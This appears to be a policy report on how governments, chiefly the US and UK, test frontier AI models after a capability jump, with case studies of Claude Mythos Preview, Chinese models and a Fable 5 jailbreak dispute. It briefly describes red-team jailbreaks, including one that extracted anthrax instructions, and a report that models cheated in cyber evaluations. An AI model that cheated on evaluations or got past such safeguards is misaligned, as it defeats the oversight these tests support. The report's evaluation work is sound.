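# Surge technical expertise for government assessment of an AI capability jump

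## What must a government find out after an AI capability jump, and who can do the work?

A capability jump is a sudden, large rise in what the best artificial intelligence (AI) models can do, beyond what governments had planned for. It normally comes with a new frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build most of these models, so their employees usually see a jump before officials hear of it.

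Governments study new models through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Some employ a permanent team of evaluators. After a jump, that team may face more questions than it can answer in the days available. The government then needs surge capacity, meaning people and resources from outside the team that it can add quickly for a short time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, considers the 2026 release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a significant jump in AI models' ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. It judges that the US federal government was largely unprepared.

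### The first questions

Officials will first want to know whether the jump is real. Test scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. IFP points out that a model may have solved a problem by brute force, trying possibilities until one worked, or failed because the question was faulty.

A real jump may still cover only some fields. A model that has become much better at breaking into computers may be no better at biology. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists abilities worth checking: psychological manipulation, AI research, acting without human direction, and knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks.

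A government must also find out who else has the new ability, or soon will. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals from 2026, puts China's AI sector roughly seven to eight months behind the US frontier. An estimate like that gives defenders a rough deadline. Theft would bring the deadline forward, because anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and has enough computers can run the model at once.

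Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. As long as only the company has the model's weights, outsiders can misuse the model only by getting past these safeguards, so officials need to know how hard that is.

Officials use the answers to decide what to restrict and what to patch. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, describes two such decisions from June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. A presidential order also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that is to work with companies to find software flaws and decide which patches go out first. Officials need to know what the model can do to target either measure well.

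Testing supplies only part of this information. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists factors that would shape a government's response to a dangerous new system. Many of these factors concern people and can't be learned from test results, such as who the developer is, how seriously it takes safety, what pressures it is under, and how aware the government itself is of such threats and how well it has prepared for them. The paper proposes that a government agency regularly interview employees of the leading companies, so that it would know some of this before an emergency.

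### How an assessment proceeds

Evaluators first need access to the model, and the kind of access they get limits what they can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. With black-box access, which is often all that outside evaluators get, they send the model queries and read its responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further on their own material). White-box access gives them full access to the internals. The paper suggests that grey-box access might suit a release with a significant capability jump, and white-box access a step change in ability or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

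Testing the product that ordinary customers use is a poor way to assess a model, because safeguards hide the upper limit of what the model can do and query caps may leave too few results for sound statistics. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, a copy without the training that makes the model refuse. The company has to agree to provide this access, and even an established government evaluator can be refused. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's evaluation body, faced refusals from both companies.

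Evaluators then need a test environment with secure computers, the tools the model may use, and scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it use those tools and work through a long task. The company must also issue accounts, log what evaluators do and assign staff to help them, and Charnock and colleagues warn that it may have nobody with both the experience and the time. Standard terms and a named liaison would shorten the delay, and both can be in place before any crisis.

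Once the environment is ready, evaluators run the tests they already have, which is the quick part of the work. Public benchmarks and familiar attack prompts give a rough idea of a model's abilities and expose its obvious weaknesses.

Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training, takes longer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scorecard of companies' safety policies, gave one company half marks on this point. The company had promised to use such methods to overcome refusals and avoid underestimating its models, but it had not shown that its efforts would match those of a real attacker. Matching a real attacker is the right standard for a government too, because officials want to know what a determined and well-equipped enemy could get out of the model. A few days of prompting may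 fall well short of that.

Elicitation also matters when judging whether a jump is real. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found in 2024 that on certain tasks, changing the elicitation affected results far more than changing the model version. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, uses that finding to argue that a claim about a model's ability describes only one test configuration unless it explains the elicitation used. If evaluators test a new model with carefully tuned tools and compare it with old scores from a crude set-up, any jump they see may owe more to the tools than to the model. Testing the new model with a cruder set-up than the old one could hide a real jump.

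Evaluators have to test the new model and earlier models with the same set-up, so the older models must remain available. Comparing the new model with human experts is harder to arrange. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes tests built around tasks that would take a person days or weeks, so a human expert who attempts the same task for comparison needs that long too. Unless someone has already collected human results, evaluators in a hurry will have to rely on specialists' guesses about how long the work would take a person.

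Someone then has to read the logs of what the model did. In open-world evaluations, reading them closely matters more than a single score. IFP describes evaluators combing through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning. The reading requires both AI and subject expertise. An AI researcher can see that the model produced a laboratory procedure, for example, but a biologist has to judge whether it would work.

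The last step is a report that officials can use, and it has to state the assessment's limits. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A team can show within days that a model does something dangerous, since one working demonstration is enough. If it finds nothing, it has learned much less, so its report should give the access it had, the methods it tried and the time it spent.

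### What extra people can speed up

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had much less time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They think evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. Such evaluators usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolding for the specific model or repeat failed runs.

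They assume a fixed number of evaluators, so longer access means more expert hours. A surge supplies more expert hours in the same number of days, and how much that helps depends on the step of the assessment.

Many people can share the work of running existing tests, reading logs and attacking safeguards, and twenty attackers will try more tricks than five. Several teams can also examine cyber, biological and other abilities at the same time. Elicitation and the design and debugging of new tests are harder to divide, because each attempt builds on the result of the one before. Comparing the model with human experts takes as long as the experts need to complete the tasks. The pace of negotiations over access depends on the company, and adding evaluators will not speed them up. A surge of staff can therefore make a week-long assessment broader and somewhat deeper, but not equivalent to a month-long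 one.

### Who has the skills

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025) examines how the US government could bring in outside AI specialists during a national security crisis. Its six authors come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI, which all work on AI risks and governance. They interviewed people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits, worked through seven imagined crises, and sorted the technical experts a government might need into eight categories. Because they considered AI emergencies of every kind, some categories are more relevant to assessing a new model than others.

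| Category | What these experts do | Where they fit after a capability jump |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Design and run tests; attack models to find weaknesses | Existing tests, elicitation, comparison, reading of logs |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Develop ways to understand and control models | Harder elicitation; study of a model's internals |
| Engineering, hardware implementation and monitoring | Fine-tune models, track computer use, build shutdown tools | Test environment; elicitation by further training |
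| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Defend against jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards) and secure interfaces | Tests of safeguards |
| Adversarial defence | Protect weights; remove hidden backdoors | Tests of safeguards; risk of theft |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated or sensitive training data | Checks for test questions that leaked into training |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Study how several models behave together | Tests of AI agents working in teams |
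| Systems safety and risk governance | Check security controls against standards; write safety cases | Terms of access; the final report |

An appendix adds a ninth heading, security engineering, for people who store weights safely and control who can reach them.

Each imagined crisis also has a list of the categories of expertise it would require. Model evaluation and red-teaming is on all seven lists. In the crisis closest to a capability jump, hackers steal a model with strong biological design skills and spread it online. Its list has only two categories, model evaluation and adversarial defence. Application-layer security is on none of the lists, even though it includes resistance to jailbreaks and one of the crises begins with a jailbreak. A government that recruited strictly by these lists would be short of the people best able to judge whether safeguards hold.

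The eight categories also leave out the biologists, chemists and other specialists who have to interpret the results. O'Brien and colleagues omit them deliberately because they expect AI experts to work in mixed teams and deal only with the AI part. But the two halves of a mixed team may not understand each other. People told researchers from the Institute for Law & AI and its partners that single-field specialists usually need far longer than a crisis lasts to develop a shared technical language. Someone who knows both AI and the other relevant field can translate from the first day, but the researchers also heard that people with world-class knowledge of both are exceedingly rare.

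Such people are scarce because each field takes years to learn, and AI expertise goes out of date quickly for anyone who does not work with the newest models. Governments have particular trouble recruiting them because hiring offices look for conventional credentials, which people in a new specialism often lack, and because top AI researchers can earn seven or eight figures a year while federal salaries stop at six. US agencies have many cybersecurity experts but few who also know AI. One interviewee said that talent in AI and biology keeps leaving government, though some groups remain at the national laboratories and the federal standards agency.

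This evidence consists of interviews, since no database of such people exists, but Horizon independently calls experts in both AI and security "extremely scarce". Horizon was recruiting for a fellowship at the time, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. It was also more hopeful than the interviewees, as it thought an expert in one field who was willing to learn the other quickly would be just as needed. For a crisis that lasts days, the interviewees' view is probably more accurate.

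A government may know exactly which experts it wants and still not get them in time. O'Brien and colleagues write that "days matter; our hiring system typically takes months." They report that even the faster legal routes into US government service routinely take three to six months, and that a security clearance can take longer. The three-to-six-month figure is best supported for temporary postings from universities and nonprofits. For another route they give weeks or months, and one expert told them that in rare cases an offer could come within several days, before the clearance process. Hiring therefore usually takes months, though the law sets no such minimum, and an agency that starts recruiting on the day of a jump should expect that delay.

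The remaining option is to borrow experts, which a government can do in four ways. It can keep a reserve of vetted experts who stay in their ordinary jobs until it calls them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a national security memorandum includes an order to set up such a reserve, called the AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The government can also pay independent evaluators and academics to remain on call. It can borrow staff from the AI companies, which have the highest concentration of the skills it needs but also a financial interest in what the assessment finds. Or it can ask an allied government to lend some of its evaluators.

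## How large are governments' own evaluation teams?

The number of experts a government must borrow after a capability jump depends partly on how many it already employs. American companies build most of the leading models, but the US government's permanent evaluation team is much smaller than Britain's.

### The US team

The main US team is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department science agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. ExecutiveGov reported that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 but left it inside NIST with similar duties. The current name dates from autumn 2026 and reflects President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" as the term for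 AI.

CAISI had slightly more than 20 staff in late 2025. Its regular budget for fiscal 2026 is $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress set aside at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, with "up to $10,000,000" going through CAISI, according to the spending agreement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, gave the same breakdown in a letter to Congress. Some trade sites give a far higher figure for the centre, including *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, in which Cummings (2026) misread the agreement and wrote that the centre had received $55 million.

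CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so IFP estimates CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. IFP also estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, the regular budget would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing or contractors, so one would expect a staff roughly in the twenties.

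NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows 93 positions for all its AI work in fiscal 2026, including CAISI's. Many of the staff outside CAISI study subjects such as deepfake detection and the effects of AI in everyday use. They know how to measure AI systems, which would help in an emergency, but few are likely to have much experience trying to make a frontier model break into a network.

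Under its official mandate, CAISSI is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, assesses foreign models, and helps industry write voluntary standards. Companies submit their models by choice. Nobody in the companies or the federal government is legally required to act on CAISSI's findings, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

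### How independent is CAISSI?

CAISI has had three heads since April 2026. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, lost the job after four days, and the Washington Post linked the dismissal to his earlier work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had previously led the Energy Department's Office of Science (MeriTalk, *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*). Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST director Arvind Raman then became acting head while keeping his main job, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

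In June the administration told CAISSI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials who gave the instruction. The pause was meant to last while agencies carried out a new presidential order on AI. Officials were also increasingly worried that advanced models could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISSI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

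The halt was partial. CAISSI has since released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and in July it published a joint assessment with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. So the officials may have been more concerned with keeping findings about American models private. The assessments of Chinese models also seem to have become narrower. Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, complained to the Commerce Secretary that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which CAISSI is supposed to study under the administration's own AI plan (Khanna, 2026).

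Republicans objected to the halt too. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISSI publish again, in a letter his office released with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers. Publishing also lets outsiders catch mistakes, which a small, hurried team is bound to make.

CAISSI formally reports to the director of NIST. In November, however, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two anonymous former officials. Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more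 prominence and perhaps more money.

There is some case for moving CAISI closer to the White House, because it had little influence where it was. Transformer reported that CAISI apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department restricted access in June. The results seem to have had little effect on that decision, which the president's advisers and cabinet members fought over. Distance did not protect the centre either, since the White House removed Burns and officials stopped publication before anyone reported the new arrangement.

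The British case suggests that a team can be close to the head of government and still publish. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute publishes much of its research, though it keeps a lot private. The US arrangement is more worrying because it came in addition to the limits on publication. If someone in the White House softened a finding about an American model, outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

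### The British team

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said in mid-2026 that it had more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. It also has policy, operations and strategy staff. Its total size is uncertain, because *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May reprinted in The Star, put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees.

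Comparisons with the US budget vary because some include CAISSI's loan and others don't. At the exchange rate in The Star's article, £66 million is about $88 million, which is nearly nine times CAISSI's regular budget but just under six times its budget with the loan. The Associated Press used the regular budget and put CAISSI's funding at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer counted the loan and gave the ratio as almost six to one. Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times CAISSI's staff. If the British total was close to 100, CAISSI had no more than about 33 people in July 2026.

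UK AISI recruits from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. In its budget submission, NIST assumes salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000 for most of the technical staff it wants to add to CAISI. Many of UK AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some of them call the job a "tour of duty", a phrase Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also used when he told Congress how CAISI should attract people.

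The British institute can also draw on a larger pool of candidates. It hires from around the world (an American leads its red team), while CAISSI accepts only US citizens. NIST cited a "severe shortage of candidates" in an earlier job notice, yet none of CAISSI's teams was hiring when NIST last updated *Careers at CAISSI*, on 30 September 2026.

UK AISI's larger staff has produced more visible work than CAISSI's. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). It had also run exercises to prepare other parts of government for a crisis, and built testing software that other governments and companies use. Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISSI found. That comparison may be unfair to CAISSI, which shares results with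 companies in confidence. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and the companies do not tell it how they train their best models.

### Teams in other countries

The Star reports that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes. Their sizes are less well documented, as are those of South Korea's institute and the European Union's AI Office. The Star describes the British institute as one of the largest and best funded in the world, so most of the others are probably smaller. Total headcounts would not show how many evaluators these bodies could deploy after a jump, because some staff may write guidance or standards, as some of CAISI's do.

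### Other US agencies with relevant skills

The US government has experts beyond CAISI's own staff. CAISI chairs the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, through which agencies test models together. In March 2026 its other members were the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST, the Energy Department brought in ten of its National Laboratories when the taskforce began. Members agreed to lend expertise and technical equipment, and to take part in joint red-teaming.

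These agencies could supply many of the subject specialists that CAISI lacks. The National Laboratories have experts in weapons science and some of the country's most powerful computers. The NSA has highly skilled hackers and its own AI Security Center. But these specialists already have full-time jobs, and an agency's membership of the taskforce does not show how many of them it could release in a given week. Membership does not guarantee access to the model either. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, banks and other essential services, belongs to TRAINS through its parent department. IFP found that CISA still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after the model's release.

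The presidential order of June 2026 also divided responsibility for the work by directing the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed CAISI was already doing this. A second group adds capacity if the two share tests and results. Otherwise, the government will have split very few experts between two teams and may ask a company for the same access twice.

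### What can a team of about 20 do at once?

CAISI has six teams, which cover cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the security of AI agents, general capabilities, AI in everyday use, and partnerships. Twenty people spread evenly across them would make three or four per team, including managers. The real numbers surely differ, but a handful of people would still be the first to handle a jump in biological ability.

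A few experts can do useful work, especially with automated tools. CAISI has built a system that searches for successful attacks on a model by repeatedly altering and improving earlier ones. The New York Times described four UK AISI experts using a program to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. Once such a tool exists, running it on a new model takes more computing but not many more people. Small teams are much more limited when they have to design a new test or read long logs of what a model did.

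CAISI's staff also have plenty of other work. The administration's AI plan gives the centre seventeen tasks. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed some of the centre's projects, including guidelines for running evaluations, workshops on obstacles to using AI in health care and finance, and a request for advice on agent security that drew about 400 responses. Officials could postpone most of this for a week or two and move nearly all the technical staff to one urgent model. Tests of other new models would be harder to postpone, since two companies may release much stronger models within weeks of each other. CAISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since its early days, and NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

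In its fiscal 2027 budget request, NIST expected CAISI to publish four rapid evaluations that year on its existing budget, or eight if Congress paid for 34 more positions. CAISI also does tests that it never publishes, so the target understates its work. Even so, a team that plans to publish four rapid evaluations a year has little spare capacity for a crisis.

Briefings also take time. After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, Fall held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. In a team this small, the people who understand the results best will often have to stop testing to explain them.

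Borrowed experts would add to the permanent staff's workload before they reduced it. Someone on the permanent staff has to show them the test environment, give them tasks and check their results. If twenty outside biologists and AI researchers joined a chemistry and biology team of four, each permanent member would have five newcomers to supervise. For the first few days, the permanent team might get less testing done than it would have alone.

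## How fast have governments assessed new models so far?

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The British government published test results within a week. In the United States, the NSA was using the model within two weeks, but the cyberdefence agency CISA waited about nine weeks for full access.

### Who got Mythos Preview, and when

- 7 April: Anthropic announced the model but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. A company official said Anthropic had been briefing CISA and the Commerce Department on the risks and benefits, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).
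- 13 April: UK AISI published its first evaluation of the model's hacking skills. The Star reports that no other government body outside the United States had access for safety testing.
- 19 April: The NSA was using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was trying to cut the company off.
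- 21 April: CISA still had no access, although more than 40 companies and organisations did, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CAISI was reportedly testing the model. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials negotiating access for more civilian agencies, and the Treasury was negotiating too.
- 13 May: UK AISI published results for a newer version of the model.
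- About 10 June: CISA got full access, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The White House had not yet set clear rules for how the agency should use it. Officials had also discussed having CISA coordinate Mythos scans of federal networks, as Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reported.

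Several of these dates show when reporters learned of something, so an agency may have had the model earlier. UK AISI published six days after the announcement, but it may also have started testing before 7 April.

IFP writes that in the days after the release the White House hastily set up a task force across agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. It adds that agencies had uneven access to the model, which reports from Axios and Defense One confirm. Axios' story of 21 April mentions neither the task force nor the meeting, though a Treasury worried about banks would have had good reason to negotiate for the model. Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes ten weeks of work with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and national security agencies. Ten weeks before that post was 21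 April. Several agencies were therefore working on the problem that spring, but the only evidence for the task force and the meeting is IFP's account.

Neither of those would have been an assessment. CAISI and the NSA were the American bodies in a position to make one, and they did not share what they learned in April outside government.

### What UK AISI tested

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that UK AISI ran. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

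These challenges test single skills. Real attacks chain many steps together, so UK AISI had also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

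Mythos Preview did not finish the second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so UK AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

UK AISI judged only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so the institute could not say whether a well-defended network would hold. It also capped each range attempt at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving when it reached the cap. The published evaluation covers only hacking, not other risks such as biological weapons.

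UK AISI could publish so soon because it had already done most of the slow work. It had tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023 and had tested seven other models on the two ranges before Mythos Preview, so it had working tests and earlier scores for comparison. Building a range after 7 April would have taken far longer than a week.

### Did the first results hold up?

They were right about the direction but probably too low. In May a newer version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to institute figures quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Shah took this as a sign that the model had gained new abilities since its launch.

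*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points to a different explanation. It separates an early internal version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April, and attributes the "Cooling Tower" successes to the stronger version. If that is correct, UK AISI's first results came from a weaker model than the one companies were already using, and a government that relied on those results would have underestimated the model for a month. Preventing this would have required someone to make sure the institute was testing the right version, rather than more evaluators.

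The small number of attempts is a less serious problem. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck. The rise from zero to three on "Cooling Tower" is harder to explain by luck alone.

In July, however, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If those include the April runs, some of the successes may have come from shortcuts that a real network would not offer. Finding out how many would require a close reading of the logs.

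Epoch AI published its review on 11 June, 65 days after the announcement. It combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index and found that the stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% interval is wide, from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Most of the tests measure how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack, and Epoch AI was confident that the jump in this skill was real.

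It was much less sure about finding flaws in the first place. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may not be due to a more capable model, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, and heavy spending on older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead developer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, both of which would save experts' time.

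UK AISI's early findings agree with this review, partly because Epoch AI's index includes the institute's own tests. CAISI's figures offer a better check. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on a Chinese model, includes Mythos Preview for comparison. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn flaws in a browser component into an attack, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On a set of capture-the-flag challenges, Mythos Preview scored 66%, slightly below GPT-5.5's 71%. A team with time for only one of these tests could have reported either a large jump or none.

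Officials could not predict what would come next even when they measured current models correctly. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities doubled every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. In May it was still unclear whether they had begun a new trend or made a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

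### Three Chinese models

Chinese companies often publish the weights of their best models. An evaluator can download them and start at once, so these cases give a better idea of how long the testing itself takes.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May, so the testing took a month at most. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two months. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which made them much harder for developers to train for, and the model did worse on both than its American rivals. The evaluation is a good example of what a small team can do quickly with its own tests, but the published version did not cover safeguards, and CAISI estimated the model's hacking score from only some of the challenges.

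The next assessment was broader and slower. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI finished its report 22 days later, on 8 July, and published the findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Besides running the usual benchmarks, evaluators tested whether attackers could hijack the model when it worked as an agent, and how readily it answered dangerous questions about hacking and biology. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it without openly malicious framing.

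The assessment still had large gaps. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI also did not test copies of the model with the safety training removed, although anyone who downloads the weights can make one. The results therefore show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts.

In July, UK AISI partly checked CAISI's estimates by testing both models on hacking. It found them four to seven months behind the best closed models. This is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of a model released four months earlier. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek covers five fields, while AISI's covers only hacking, so the two do not conflict.

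In the third case, the two institutes worked together and had a deadline. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, after which nobody could have recalled them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model and four days before the deadline. The institutes already had experience working together, having published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024.

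The institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. It never reached the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20. But it finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, and UK AISI planned fuller tests once it could download the weights.

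| Model and tester | Time to first result | Left untested | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, UK | 6 days from announcement to publication | Defended networks; every field except hacking | Version of the model; no defended range |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, US | At most a month of testing | Safeguards; resistance to hijacking | Unclear, perhaps computing or time |
| GLM-5.2, US | 22 days from release to finished report, 31 to publication | Copies without safety training; accuracy of biology answers | Probably staff time |
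| Kimi K3, UK and US | 7 days from release to publication | Most hacking tests; every other field | Access to the weights |

The published assessments do not include the number of people who worked on them, so the entries in the last column are partly inferred. For GLM-5.2, CAISI had the weights from the first day and did not need permission to test them, yet the work took three weeks. The most likely reason is limited staff time, though setting up servers and building new tests may have taken some of that time. CAISI published the assessment nine days later. The administration had recently told the centre to stop publishing, which may have contributed to the delay.

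The short assessments were also narrow. Assessors completed two hacking tests on Kimi K3 in seven days, and neither of the assessments published within a week covered biology. A government would be mistaken to treat an assessment done that quickly as a general verdict on a model.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Attacks on safeguards can produce results even faster. UK AISI's red team took about six hours to get a new version of ChatGPT to give hacking tips. Deciding how much a successful attack matters is harder, and in June the US government had to do that in a few days.

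Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws it should have refused to look for. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

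Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence by then. It later tested older and weaker models on the same material and found that they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one working demonstration of an attack. The company had an obvious interest in this result. But the comparison is simple, and a few government evaluators with the Amazon report and the older models could have run it in a day or two.

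Administration officials give a different account. One told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken seriously enough a request to fix the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

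Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are accurate, the government had a favourable technical assessment of the safeguards and restricted the models anyway. It may have had good reasons, since officials can worry about a model even when its safeguards are strong. Still, the case is little evidence that more evaluators would have changed the decision.

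The administration lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Some of that time went into a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic and the government also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a scale based partly on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do. The two could at least have compared results on that criterion.

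### Would more people have helped?

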